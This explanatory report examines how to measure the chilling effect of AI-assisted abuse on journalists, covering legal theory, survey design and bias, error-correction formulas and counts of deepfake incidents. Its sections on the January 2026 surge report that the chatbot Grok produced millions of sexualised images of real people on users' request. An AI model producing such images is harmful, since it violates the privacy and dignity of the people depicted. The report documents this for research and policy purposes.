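# Measuring how AI-enabled intimidation affects journalism and public oversight

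## What is a chilling effect, and what would it mean to measure one in journalism?

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech or work because they fear the consequences. The phrase comes from American constitutional law, where judges use it to describe rules so vague or harsh that people avoid saying even what the law allows. Researchers now also apply it to surveillance, online harassment and reporters who drop a subject after a campaign of abuse. When that happens, the reporter loses a story and perhaps a job, and the public loses a little of its scrutiny capacity, meaning how much reporting on and checking of powerful people and institutions a society can carry out.

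AI-assisted abuse is harassment, threats, fake images or impersonation produced or spread with AI tools. It takes four main forms: fake sexual images, which "nudify" apps make from ordinary photographs; impersonation, for instance with a cloned voice; fabricated statements, in which the target appears to say something she never said; and automated mass messages. One interviewee in UN Women's *‘The goal is silence’* (2026) says, "All a bad actor needs is a photo". Journalists received versions of all four before generative AI, so a figure for abuse in general doesn't show how much of it involved AI.

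### Fear of punishment

*Measuring the Chilling Effect* (Canes-Wrone and Dorf, 2015) traces the idea to 1952, when the US Supreme Court struck down a loyalty oath that Oklahoma required of its public employees. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who agreed with the result, wrote that such pressure on teachers has "an unmistakable tendency to chill that free play of the spirit". Twelve years later the Court considered an Alabama libel rule that required critics of officials to guarantee the truth of every fact they stated. Justice William Brennan reasoned that people would then withhold even true criticism, because they doubted they could prove it in court or afford to try.

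The legal theorist Frederick Schauer turned these remarks into a general account in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), which treats a chilling effect as an act of deterrence. Someone knows, or is fairly sure, that what she wants to say is lawful, but she stays silent because she knows that courts make mistakes and that defending a case costs money. Deterring unlawful conduct does not count as a chilling effect, because laws are meant to do that.

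Canes-Wrone and Dorf add an economic reason why speech should be easy to deter: the speaker carries all of the risk but gets only a small part of the benefit. Let *b* be what a reporter gains from publishing, *B* what everyone else gains, *p* the chance of punishment and *H* the harm if it comes. A reporter who weighs personal gain against risk publishes only if *b* > *pH*, but the article is worth publishing if *b* + *B* > *pH*. Articles that meet the second condition but not the first go unwritten, although the public would have been better off with them. Journalism must have many of these, because a reporter's salary hardly depends on any one investigation. Cheap tools for abuse would raise *p*, and a fake sexual image in place of an insult would raise *H*.

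The legal definition does not quite fit this case, however. In American doctrine, as Youn (2013) states it, a chilling effect requires a governmental action that indirectly deters a speaker, which excludes abuse by a stranger using a nudify app. According to its abstract on LexBlog, *Fear and Free Speech* (2025), by University of Colorado law professor Helen Norton, argues that people who fear for their physical safety at the hands of another speaker also speak less, and speak differently. Private abuse can therefore have the same psychological effect, even where the constitutional remedy may not apply.

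### Conformity

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar at York University in Toronto, thinks Schauer's account of the psychology is wrong, or at least thin. In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) points to decades of research finding that people seldom know the law or do a cost-benefit analysis. One review he cites described the effect of deterrence as "modest to negligible". He also objects that silence is only part of the effect, because people under pressure also keep talking but conform to what they take to be the norm around them.

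Penney's alternative starts from what people do when they are unsure. In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary and only appeared to move. People tested alone gave widely varying answers. In groups of three, answering aloud, they converged on a common figure, and they kept to it when Sherif later tested them alone. Penney argues that vague laws, surveillance and online hostility create the same sort of uncertainty, and that people resolve it in the same way, by conforming. His later book, *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2025), develops this into a full conformity theory, in which the chill is worse when people are observed, uncertain, personally singled out, or facing someone with power or authority. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, reports that when Penney tried to quantify these four factors, personal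 threats came out as the strongest.

The evidence for Penney's theory and the evidence against deterrence both call for caution. Guessing how far a light moved is very different from deciding whether to name a minister, and Penney infers that findings about the first carry over to the second. The evidence against deterrence comes largely from criminal law, where punishment is remote and uncertain, whereas targeted abuse arrives the same evening. Penney accepts that personal threats online have the intensity, closeness and likelihood of swift punishment that deterrence needs in order to work. So for a reporter who finds a fake nude of herself in her inbox, the two theories predict much the same thing.

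The two accounts differ on what a researcher should look for. On Schauer's account, a reporter knows which article she gave up and could name it if asked. On Penney's, she may have drifted towards safer subjects without noticing, and would honestly answer that nothing had changed. She may also publish as many articles as before, only blander ones, so counting her articles would miss the effect.

This is a reason to distinguish self-censorship from a chilling effect. Self-censorship here means a journalist's own decision to drop, soften or not share something out of fear. "Chilling effect" is broader and also includes gradual changes that nobody decided to make. Some researchers merge the two terms. Wang and Mayer (2022) use both in *Self-Censorship Under Law* for withholding or falsifying what one says for fear of repercussions. Self-censorship on social media also needs to be counted separately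 from self-censorship in published work, because readers lose little when a reporter stops posting but keeps filing stories.

### From abuse to lost scrutiny

The worry about AI and journalism is that abuse sets off a chain of events in which reporters become afraid or exhausted, then censor themselves or quit, so less gets reported and scrutiny declines. An invented example shows where this chain can break. Dorota Wilk covers public contracts for a regional daily. She has published two articles about a waste-collection contract that went to a firm owned by the deputy mayor's brother-in-law, and she is working on a third, about the invoices. One evening somebody uses her portrait from the paper's website to make a fake nude and posts it in the city's largest Facebook group. The next day a recording circulates in which her cloned voice offers to bury a story for money. She then receives four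 hundred messages, many nearly identical and some containing her home address.

Exposure means having been the target of abuse, whether or not the abuse changed anything. A researcher can count the traces it leaves, such as files, accounts and posting times, provided Wilk saved them before the platform took them down. Working out which of them were made with AI is harder. The count also doesn't measure how many people the attacks frightened, because if a colleague screens Wilk's inbox, she may never see most of the four hundred messages.

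Suppose Wilk does see them and is afraid at first, mostly because of the address. A month later she is more tired than afraid, and exhaustion silences people too. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes a journalist who said in its survey that she resigned in December 2023 because she could not cope with "the relentless pressure". Researchers can observe this link through self-reports, diagnoses and sick leave, but fear or exhaustion does not determine what a person will do. Wilk might publish out of anger, or share the byline and carry on.

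Wilk locks her social media accounts, which any outsider can see. Researchers can observe this kind of behaviour directly. For example, *The Chilling* (2025), a study of journalists on social media, found that they delay their replies after toxic responses. That is a small change, though, and the study raises leaving the platform only as a possibility. Wilk also tells her editor that the invoices don't quite add up to a story, and she turns to school renovations instead. Nobody outside that conversation sees this, and even the editor may not recognise it as a chilling effect, since reporters drop weak stories every week. The locked accounts are poor evidence of the dropped article, because many people lock their accounts without dropping a story.

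If she later moves to the sports desk or gives up journalism, that is exit, which covers leaving a post, a subject area or the profession. Personnel records show the date but rarely the true reason, and reporters at regional newspapers have many other reasons to leave. In an account that does not involve AI, an environmental journalist in India quoted by Posetti and colleagues describes a case between staying and leaving. She is still a journalist but speaks of "withdrawing from investigative reporting" after false allegations spread through WhatsApp and local activists confronted her relatives.

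The third article is not lost if a colleague takes over the invoices, if a rival paper already has them, or if they would have led nowhere. Measuring this kind of loss means examining the archive to see how many articles deal with contracts, how many rest on documents, and whom they name. Expert-coded press freedom indices, which score whole countries from specialists' ratings, are far too coarse for this. The loss can also extend beyond Wilk's own work. Two younger colleagues who watched that week may decide never to report on the deputy mayor. Neither received a message, so a count of targets leaves them out.

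The public may lose nothing when an article goes unpublished, if the city's auditor finds the overcharging anyway, and a published article may change nothing. Measuring scrutiny itself would mean looking at audits opened, contracts put out to tender again, or the price the city pays per tonne of rubbish. Scrutiny can also fall when no article is lost. Suppose Wilk publishes after all, but half the city has heard the recording. Penney describes a tactic of flooding, in which governments or others release so much false material that people give up trying to tell what is true. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, he says that AI-generated text and deepfakes have enormously increased the capacity to do this. Readers who give up will not act on Wilk's invoices.

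Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all attacked reporters become seriously frightened, a third of those drop a story, half of the dropped stories appear nowhere else, and a quarter of those missing stories would have put something right. Then about 2 per cent of attacks, or one in 48, would keep such a story from the public. A survey that measured only fear would report 50 per cent. Whether 2 per cent is small depends on the number of attacks, which is what cheap tools change most directly.

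### Counting work that nobody did

Nobody keeps a record of the articles that reporters decided not to pursue. We can call Wilk's third article lost only if we know what would have happened without the abuse. This counterfactual can't be observed, so every figure for a chilling effect includes some guess about it.

Courts have long been wary of claims about chilling effects. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to government surveillance partly because the alleged chill was "too speculative". In *Chill*, Kinsley (2020) argues that the doctrine rests on faulty assumptions about what people know and how they conform, and that judges should abandon it. This objection to presuming a chill is also a fair reason to try measuring one.

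Canes-Wrone and Dorf looked for a chilling effect in abortion rather than speech. They wanted to test the Supreme Court's tacit assumption that speech is uniquely easy to chill, but they admit that the available data also influenced the choice. To study speech, they would have needed data on its amount or quality before and after a restrictive law, and as far as they could find, nobody had collected any. Abortion rates had been recorded for decades, so they compared them with state laws banning abortion late in pregnancy. They looked at the month or so before the cut-off, when abortion was still legal. Without a chilling effect, the number of abortions in that period should hold steady or rise a little, as some women had them earlier to meet the deadline. Instead the number fell, even after controlling for the number of providers and public opinion. This design depends on a record of lawful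 abortions, and newspapers don't keep a similar record of the stories they abandon.

Surveying journalists is the obvious alternative, but respondents would have to say what they would have written without the threat, which Penney described to Hendrix as having to "try to prove a counterfactual." Wilk may not know, because she told her editor the story was weak and by now she may believe it.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. In a random sample, researchers draw names by lot from a list of the whole group, so everyone has a known chance of selection and the results describe the group within a calculable margin. In a purposive sample, they recruit through chosen networks. The UN Women survey did this, partly to keep out fake responses, and Posetti and colleagues call its results "not generalizable". The danger is selection bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from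 those who don't in the thing being studied. Suppose 200 of 1,000 reporters have dropped a story out of fear. If 30 per cent of those 200 reply but only 10 per cent of the rest do, the researcher gets 60 yeses and 80 noes and reports 43 per cent instead of 20. A bigger survey with the same reply rates gives the same wrong answer. The bias can also lead to an underestimate, because reporters who have left the profession tend to drop off mailing lists.

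Comparing abused reporters with others also makes it hard to separate correlation from cause. If abused reporters drop more stories, abuse may be the reason, but the subjects that attract abuse, such as corruption, may also attract lawsuits and make editors nervous, which would produce the same pattern. The comparison can also hide a real effect. Prominent and productive reporters draw the most attacks, so abused reporters may well publish more than their colleagues while still publishing less than they would have without the abuse.

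A better comparison follows the same people over time, alongside a group not exposed to the shock. Wang and Mayer did this for Hong Kong's national security law of June 2020. Hong Kong Twitter users were more than twice as likely as a random control group to delete old posts, and over a third more likely to delete or restrict their accounts. The control group helps rule out changes that affected Twitter users everywhere, but is less useful for ruling out other events that happened only in Hong Kong. Selection bias is also a problem in a second analysis, of what people talked about, because Wang and Mayer collected those posts in August 2022, when the most frightened users may already have closed their accounts.

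Researchers call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. Suppose Wilk's paper ran 24 articles on public contracts in the year before the attack and 15 in the year after, while a similar paper in the next city went from 20 to 17. The first fell by nine and the second by three, so the estimated effect is six lost articles. This estimate is right only if, without the attack, coverage at both papers would have changed by the same amount. If Wilk's paper also laid off a reporter that year, the layoff caused some of the six lost articles. If reporters in the next city heard about the fake nude and became more cautious too, six is too low.

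Those six articles would measure the effect of the abuse, but not the effect of AI. To measure that, the counterfactual has to change from a year without any attack to a year in which the same enemies attacked Wilk without AI, using a crude photomontage, an anonymous letter, and as many messages as they were willing to type.

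## How much AI-made abuse do journalists receive, and how can it be identified?

Comparing abuse that involved AI with abuse that didn't requires telling the two apart, and for most abuse researchers can't. They have tried compiling lists of known cases, asking journalists, and using software to sort messages or images. The results are hard to reconcile. One list has about a hundred journalists worldwide over two years, while about a fifth of the women journalists who answered one survey said AI had played a part in abuse against them.

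### Lists of known cases

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, collects cases of deepfakes. A deepfake is video, audio or an image created or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they didn't. RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)* (2026) reports that deepfakes targeted at least 100 journalists in 27 countries between December 2023 and December 2025. Women made up 74 per cent of the cases, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Journalists, Especially Women, Worldwide* (2026). That page is an AI-written summary of RSF's work, so the percentage is worth checking against RSF's own analysis.

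The figure of 100 is a count of people. The number of fakes must be far larger, since RSF notes that a single journalist may face hundreds at once. RSF also says its documented cases are only the visible part of the problem.

Free Press Unlimited, a Dutch organisation that supports journalists, did a similar count for Europe. It searched Mapping Media Freedom, a database of attacks on the press, for incidents in which somebody had used AI to obstruct or intimidate a journalist. Its article *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists' safety and press freedom* reports 58 of them between 2022 and 2026. Seventeen were scams, 16 had links to Russian disinformation campaigns, five were sexual deepfakes and five were political attacks. The article does not describe the other 15.

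By May 2026 the database held 6,092 violations going back to 2020, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *World Press Freedom Day*. The 58 AI incidents come to roughly 1 per cent of that total, although the periods don't match exactly. The low share could mean that AI is still a minor tool for people who attack the press, or that few AI incidents reach the database. For a case to be recorded, the journalist has to know about the fake and think it worth reporting, and somebody has to recognise that AI was involved.

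Sexual deepfakes often go unnoticed. The British broadcaster Cathy Newman found one of herself only because she was investigating the subject, according to Women Press Freedom's *UK* (2024). When Free Press Unlimited searched for websites with explicit deepfakes of Dutch women, it found, with relatively little effort, 13 women, three of them journalists. Its database search had found five sexual cases among 58 incidents (9 per cent), covering all of Europe over several years. Free Press Unlimited also cites an estimate that 96 to 98 per cent of all deepfakes online are non-consensual sexual content. Part of this gap may be real, because a trusted face from television is more useful to a fraudster than a stranger's. But the Dutch search suggests that the database also misses many sexual cases.

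Comparing two incomplete lists can give a rough estimate of how many cases both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that RSF lists 40 European journalists, Free Press Unlimited lists 50, and ten names appear on both. Free Press Unlimited has found a quarter of RSF's cases. If it has also found a quarter of all cases, the total is about 200. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a journalist more likely to be on the other. In practice, a famous presenter will probably be on both lists and a regional reporter such as Dorota Wilk on neither, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Even so, a minimum that allows for hidden cases would be more useful than a bare count, and the two organisations could calculate one by comparing names.

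### Is a fake advert intimidation?

Scams are the largest group among the 58 incidents, and RSF also names them as the most common use of journalists' faces. In one, an AI-generated advert showed Gabriel Mellqvist, a Swedish financial journalist, endorsing an investment platform. About 500 investors lost about 500 million kronor (46 million euros), and Mellqvist said he was frustrated by the damage to his reputation. But the fraudsters were not trying to silence him, because they needed his good name and would have gained nothing by driving him out of journalism.

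Using AI tools to impersonate a journalist is AI-assisted abuse whatever the purpose. Intimidation is a narrower category, and researchers studying chilling effects need to know how much of the abuse is intimidation. RSF sorts deepfakes by whether they are meant to make money, sway opinion or humiliate the journalist. The relevant laws also depend on the type of fake. RSF's *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)* (2026) points newsrooms to fraud, identity theft and defamation law for impersonation in general, and to laws on intimate images for pornographic deepfakes.

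Sorting by purpose works badly for deepfakes that aim to sway opinion, because some use a journalist's credibility and others attack the journalist's honesty. In September 2025, for example, a Facebook video made the trusted Portuguese presenter Pedro Benevides appear to claim that his government had conspired with drug companies during the Covid-19 pandemic. A fake audio clip from 2023 instead attacked the Slovak journalist Monika Todova by making her appear to plot with a politician to rig an election. The invented recording of Wilk offering to bury a story attacked her honesty in much the same way.

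The purpose of AI-made abuse is also often unknown. In 2024, an AI-manipulated video falsely showed the Serbian journalist Dinko Gruhonjić making a remark about a notorious war criminal, and established media outlets shared it. Death threats followed. Free Press Unlimited says it was not clear who made the video.

It is better to judge whether a fake is intimidation by its content alone. A fake that discredits, humiliates or threatens the journalist counts as intimidation, while one that only uses the journalist's face or voice is counted separately. By this rule the Gruhonjić and Todova fakes are intimidation and the Mellqvist and Benevides fakes are not. Anything that happens afterwards, including the angry calls that RSF says journalists receive from scam victims, is recorded as an outcome. A study that classified fakes by whether threats followed could not test whether intimidation has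 consequences, because it would have chosen its cases for having them.

The rule clearly covers the five sexual and five political cases on Free Press Unlimited's list, or 17 per cent of the 58. Some of the Russian cases and some of the 15 undescribed ones may also belong there, and if all of them did, the share would be 71 per cent. The number of AI intimidation incidents in this database is therefore somewhere between 10 and 41.

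### What journalists report

Most cases never reach a monitoring organisation, but surveys can capture them by asking journalists directly. In the UN Women survey, which ran from 27 August to 13 November 2025, Posetti and colleagues asked whether, "to the best of your knowledge", any online abuse the respondent had experienced had involved AI. Of the 314 women journalists and media workers who answered, 19.4 per cent said yes, 76.4 per cent said no, and the rest preferred not to say. The share who said yes was higher among human rights defenders and activists (28.2 per cent) and among writers and other public communicators (30.3 per cent). Across all 558 women who answered, it was 23.8 per cent.

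Another question in the survey gives a much lower figure. Respondents ticked the kinds of abuse they had personally been subjected to, and Posetti and colleagues report that 4.5 per cent of 353 women journalists ticked deepfakes or manipulated images and video. That is about 16 women, compared with about 61 who said AI had been involved in some way. Even if all 16 were among the 61, about 45 women must have meant something else.

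It is unclear what respondents counted as "artificial intelligence technologies". They could have been thinking of cloned voices, messages that looked machine-written, or the algorithms that decide which posts people see, which Posetti and colleagues themselves blame for spreading abuse. The 4.5 per cent figure for "manipulated images" isn't a pure AI figure either, because it covers crude photomontages made without AI. The smaller figure is best read as a measure of one fairly concrete kind of attack, most of which probably involves AI by now, and the larger one as a measure of how many women suspect that AI was used against them.

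People who repeat these figures often change the group the percentages refer to. *Seksualni deepfake sadržaji dovode online nasilje nad ženama do prelomne tačke* (2026), published in November by the Bosnian broadcaster Federalna, described the quarter as a share of women who had experienced online violence. But 558 women answered the AI question and only about 448 women in the sample had reported online violence, so some of those who answered had no abuse to judge. Among women journalists, 314 answered and about 265 had reported abuse. If all 61 who said yes were among those 265, the share of abused women journalists who suspected AI would be 23 per cent rather than 19.

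The question also has no time limit, so 19.4 per cent is not a yearly rate. The survey recruited women through professional networks, so its results do not describe women journalists in general. Still, 16 women in one sample of a few hundred reported deepfakes or manipulated images, which suggests that the hundred or so journalists RSF counted worldwide are a small fraction of the real number.

### Correcting for wrong guesses

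The wording "to the best of your knowledge" is appropriate because respondents were guessing. Some will have mistaken AI-made abuse for the work of a person, and others will have blamed AI for abuse that people produced. Epidemiologists have a formula for the same problem with imperfect medical tests.

The formula needs two quantities. Sensitivity is the share of women who did receive AI-made abuse and say so. Specificity is the share of women who did not receive it and correctly say no. The women who answer yes are then a mixture of correct answers and false alarms:

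observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose women journalists recognise AI-made abuse half the time (a sensitivity of 0.5), and one in twenty of those who received none wrongly blames AI (a specificity of 0.95). If 19.4 per cent report AI-made abuse, the true rate is then (0.194 − 0.05) / (0.5 − 0.05), or 32 per cent. Among 1,000 women, 320 would have received AI-made abuse, and 160 of them would report it. Another 34 of the remaining 680 would report it by mistake, for a total of 194.

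Now suppose that one in five of the women who received no AI-made abuse wrongly blames AI. Specificity is then 0.8, and the formula gives a number just below zero. Even if none of the 1,000 women had received AI-made abuse, 200 would have said yes, about as many as actually did.

The table shows the true rate, given 19.4 per cent observed, for a range of assumptions. Values below zero appear as 0.

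| Sensitivity | Specificity 0.99 | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.90 | Specificity 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 63% | 58% | 47% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 32% | 24% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 23% | 19% | 13% | 0 |

The survey doesn't establish which cell is right, and there are reasons to expect both kinds of error. The true rate may be higher than the observed one because a good fake text looks like any other text and, as Newman's case shows, a woman can't report an image she has never seen. In the other direction, news coverage of deepfakes and bots encourages people to suspect AI where there is none. A woman who receives four hundred near-identical messages may well assume that a machine wrote them when members of a hostile group pasted the same text.

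The errors matter even more for trends. Suppose the true rate is 20 per cent in two successive years and sensitivity stays at 0.5. In the first year specificity is 0.95, so the measured rate is 14 per cent. By the second year everybody has read about AI abuse and become more suspicious, specificity has fallen to 0.85, and the measured rate is 22 per cent. AI abuse would appear to have risen by more than half, although the true rate had not changed.

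Researchers could estimate both quantities by showing some respondents a mix of abusive messages and images, some known to be made with AI and some known not to be, and asking them to identify the ones made with AI. The test would be imperfect because people look more closely in an experiment than they do at their own inbox. But it would greatly narrow the ranges in the table, and it would cost little compared with the survey.

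### Sorting messages by machine

Software can check far more messages than a journalist could remember, and it doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report abuse. Peña-Fernández, Peña-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Shooting the Messenger?*, examined replies on X, formerly Twitter, around Spain's general election of 23 July 2023. Over 14 days, they collected 60,684 replies to posts by the 100 media outlets and the 100 journalists with the most followers. They translated the replies into English, ran a language model trained to recognise hate speech, and reviewed its output by hand to remove mistakes.

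The researchers were left with 1,478 replies containing harassment or hate, which they report as 2.42 per cent. About a third of these attacked other people, usually in arguments about the election. The journalists or outlets were at least partly the target of 906 replies, or 1.5 per cent. Individual journalists received about twice as many hostile replies as outlets did. Men and women received similar amounts, but 13 per cent of the hostile replies to women were sexist, against 2.7 per cent of those to men. (The article's text compares the women's figure with 5.88 per cent, which its table gives as the share for all journalists.) Only 41 replies were sexist, so the researchers treat this difference as a trend and not a firm result.

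These figures cover abuse in general and are probably too low. Manual review removed false positives but could not recover hostile replies that the model had missed, and Spanish insults may lose their force when translated into English. The study also excluded private messages, where much of the worst abuse arrives.

The study also can't show how much of the abuse involved AI, and a better classifier of the same kind wouldn't help. The software sorts messages by meaning, so "corrupt liar" gets the same label whether a furious reader typed it or a program generated it. Researchers would need other evidence to say anything about authorship, such as when the accounts were created or how fast they post. Even that mostly reveals coordination, which people have long managed without AI. Repeated wording can mislead, because one person can paste the same message four hundred times without AI, and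 a language model can vary the wording so that the messages look more like the work of four hundred angry readers.

We can be certain that AI made something only when the tool leaves a record. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, leaves one when X users ask it in a public thread to edit a photograph, because X's data distinguish images Grok produced from those users uploaded. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, used this to collect about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. In 50,041 of them, Grok had generated an image that the researchers could still retrieve. They used another AI model to look for conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate or sexualised picture of a real person and Grok produced one.

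The model flagged 2,643 conversations. A human annotator checked every one and confirmed 1,526, so 42 per cent of the flags were false alarms. Without the check, the researchers would have reported 5.3 per cent of conversations instead of 3.05. The model's specificity was high, at roughly 98 per cent, but there were some 48,500 ordinary conversations and only 1,526 real cases, so even a small error rate produced many false alarms. Any attempt to pick out rare AI-made abuse from a journalist's inbox will have the same problem.

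Missed cases are harder to rule out. In a test on 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations, the model caught over 98 per cent of the requests for such images, but it missed at least one. Because 95 per cent of the full set was unflagged, each request missed in the test could represent about 470 in the full set. If one miss per 100 unflagged conversations is typical, the true share is closer to 4 per cent than 3. Fontana and colleagues also had to judge consent from the wording. In 57 cases users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and leaving these out gives the study's lower estimate of 2.94 per cent.

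The study does not give a number for journalists. Its categories for the people in the pictures included celebrities, politicians, content creators and private individuals, and the model assigned these roles correctly only 52 per cent of the time. The model was much more accurate on gender, and classified 81 per cent of those targeted as feminine-presenting. A small group of 170 users who asked more than once accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and nine users accounted for a fifth.

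### The surge of January 2026

Fontana and colleagues began collecting data after the worst of the Grok image abuse had passed. The Independent reported that on 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people, including by undressing them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over the following 11 days. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65 per cent) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, which suggests a total of about three million.

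Other analysts got different shares. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that sexualised images of women made up 41 per cent of the total, or 1.8 million. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud examined 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing. TechSpot (2026) reported a separate calculation of up to 85 per cent. The analysts counted different things on different days, and an image of a woman in a bikini might be included in one total but not another.

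Posetti and colleagues describe the CCDH's three million images as "nudified", which goes further than the evidence. The CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the prompts and had not determined consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the images may therefore show people who don't exist, or users who asked for pictures of themselves. The number of real people shown undressed without their permission is lower than three million by an unknown amount.

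The fall from 65 per cent in January to about 3 per cent in February and March also doesn't show that X's restrictions worked, because Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person, a much stricter test than whether an image looks sexual. They did find that the abuse continued after the restrictions, with cases throughout the period and a peak above 6 per cent on one day.

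Reporters were probably among those pictured, but the coverage names other people. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* lists singers, actors and politicians, including Sweden's deputy prime minister Ebba Busch. The UN Women survey closed six weeks before the feature appeared, so its 4.5 per cent figure does not measure the surge's effect on journalists.

### How platforms and governments responded

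X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added more technical blocks on 14 January to stop it from undressing people. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reported that governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations and that several countries banned Grok. The European Commission began a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that regulates large online platforms.

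Free Press Unlimited reports that Denmark has amended its copyright law to give everyone a right to their own likeness and voice, which an unauthorised deepfake would violate. In the Netherlands, the maker of a sexual deepfake of the television presenter Welmoed Sijtsma received 180 hours of community service. But the Dutch deepfakes that Free Press Unlimited found, including those of the three journalists, were still online when it published its article.

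These responses affect what researchers can count. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier audit of X in which reports of non-consensual sexual images led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such images led to fast removals. A well-advised journalist would therefore file a copyright complaint, and the platform would record her case as a copyright dispute. Outside researchers can't easily collect the missing data themselves. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research on the problem by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems.

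### The newest figures

The most recent European count covers 2026 up to late November. *Violence is not part of the job* (2026), by MFRR, the consortium that runs the Mapping Media Freedom database, reports 52 cases of gender-based violence against women media professionals in EU member and candidate countries. Seventy-one per cent, or about 37, happened online, but the consortium doesn't say how many of those involved AI. For 2025, *Gender based violence a growing weapon against women journalists*, by consortium member ECPMF, mentions one case of AI-made nude pictures, involving two Italian journalists, and describes such incidents as "still emerging".

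The database recorded 37 online cases in a year, across about three dozen countries and after a surge of millions of images. That is too few to be a credible measure of how often women journalists face abuse online. In the UN Women survey alone, about 265 women journalists had experienced online violence at work at some time. The database can show which incidents became serious or public enough for somebody to record.

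A better count would start from journalists instead of incidents. Researchers could draw names at random from union or press-card registers and, with each person's consent, search for fakes of them on the main platforms and known deepfake sites. This would find images that the targets didn't know about, and it would give a rate because researchers would know how many journalists they had searched for. RSF already advises newsrooms to monitor their journalists' names online to catch attacks early. If newsrooms recorded the results, including the names for which they found nothing, they would already be doing much of this work. The search would miss fakes shared only in private messages and closed groups, which may still reach the journalist's family or editor.

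## How many journalists say they censor themselves because of abuse?

In the UN Women survey of late 2025, 45 per cent of women journalists said they censored themselves on social media in response to online violence, and 22 per cent said they did so at work. In a similar survey in 2020, 30 per cent said they censored themselves on social media. Asking journalists is the most direct way to find out whether abuse changes what they say and write, because counts of abuse, whether or not it involved AI, measure only exposure.

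These figures all cover abuse in general, because the self-censorship questions did not mention AI. In the 2025 survey, the researchers asked about AI separately, and they have not published how many of the women who suspected AI was involved in their abuse also censored themselves. Euronews (2026) nonetheless opened its article on the survey by reporting that AI-powered abuse was pushing women out of public life.

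### Two surveys, five years apart

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, ran the first survey with the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ), a non-profit, between 24 September and 13 November 2020. The full results came out in 2022 in *The Chilling*, which is separate from the 2025 study of the same name about journalists' replies on social media. The researchers sent the questionnaire, in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish, through their own networks and partner organisations, and respondents passed it on to colleagues. The researchers could not draw names at random because there is no worldwide list of journalists.

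Posetti, Harrison and Waisbord (2020) add in *Online Attacks on Women Journalists Leading to ‘Real World’ Violence* that the recruits included people who had taken part in UNESCO and ICFJ programmes, and call the group "self-selecting". Of 1,210 responses, 901 passed a validity check. These came from 125 countries, and 714 were from women.

The researchers asked how "the level of online violence you experience" affected respondents' journalism and their dealings with sources and audiences. The most common answer, from 214 women (30 per cent), was that they censored themselves on social media, while 143 women (20 per cent) said they had withdrawn from all online interaction. Women who had withdrawn may have ticked only the second answer, because they no longer posted on social media. If the two groups didn't overlap, half of the women had either censored themselves on social media or withdrawn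 from online interaction.

Posetti and colleagues ran the UN Women survey five years later, in the same five languages. They recruited in much the same way but added UN Women's networks, because they also wanted to hear from human rights defenders and activists. They also invited participants from 2020 who had agreed to help with later research. They received 1,588 valid responses and analysed the 874 from people who had answered all the key questions. These included 641 women from 119 countries and 210 men.

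Respondents could choose more than one profession. The 641 women made 829 choices, so at least 94 must have chosen two or three. Some of the women counted as journalists in 2025 are therefore also activists, a group the 2020 survey did not target. Including them probably didn't raise the self-censorship figure, because activists reported slightly less self-censorship than journalists did.

The 2025 question listed reactions to "the online violence I experience" and asked respondents to tick all that applied. Of the 351 women journalists who answered, 159 (45.3 per cent) ticked "I self-censor on social media" and 76 (21.7 per cent) ticked "I self-censor at work". Respondents could tick both, so the share who ticked at least one is between 45 and 67 per cent.

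### What does a tick mean?

The key findings in Posetti and colleagues' April 2026 report put the share of women journalists who self-censor at 45 per cent, without specifying that this figure covers only social media. The figure for self-censorship at work is less than half as large, and it matters more to the public. Neither figure comes with a definition of self-censorship. Missing definitions are a common weakness in the field. The UK government's *Rapid Evidence Review on Harassment and Censorship* reports that many surveys don't define harassment and leave respondents to decide what it covers.

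A reporter who says "I self-censor on social media" could mean that she no longer posts photographs of her children, or that she no longer shares her own articles. Yusra Jabeen, a journalist in Pakistan, used a Facebook group to share her interview with a veteran feminist activist. People accused her of blasphemy, a troll contacted her editor, and her colleagues asked her to take the post down. In a case like that, self-censorship on social media harms the public because fewer people see the journalism.

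The survey answer "I self-censor at work" is ambiguous too. Posetti and colleagues also describe it as self-censoring "in the workplace", which could mean dropping a story or keeping quiet in an editorial meeting. A woman who softened one paragraph in 2022 would tick the same box as a woman who gave up covering a ministry.

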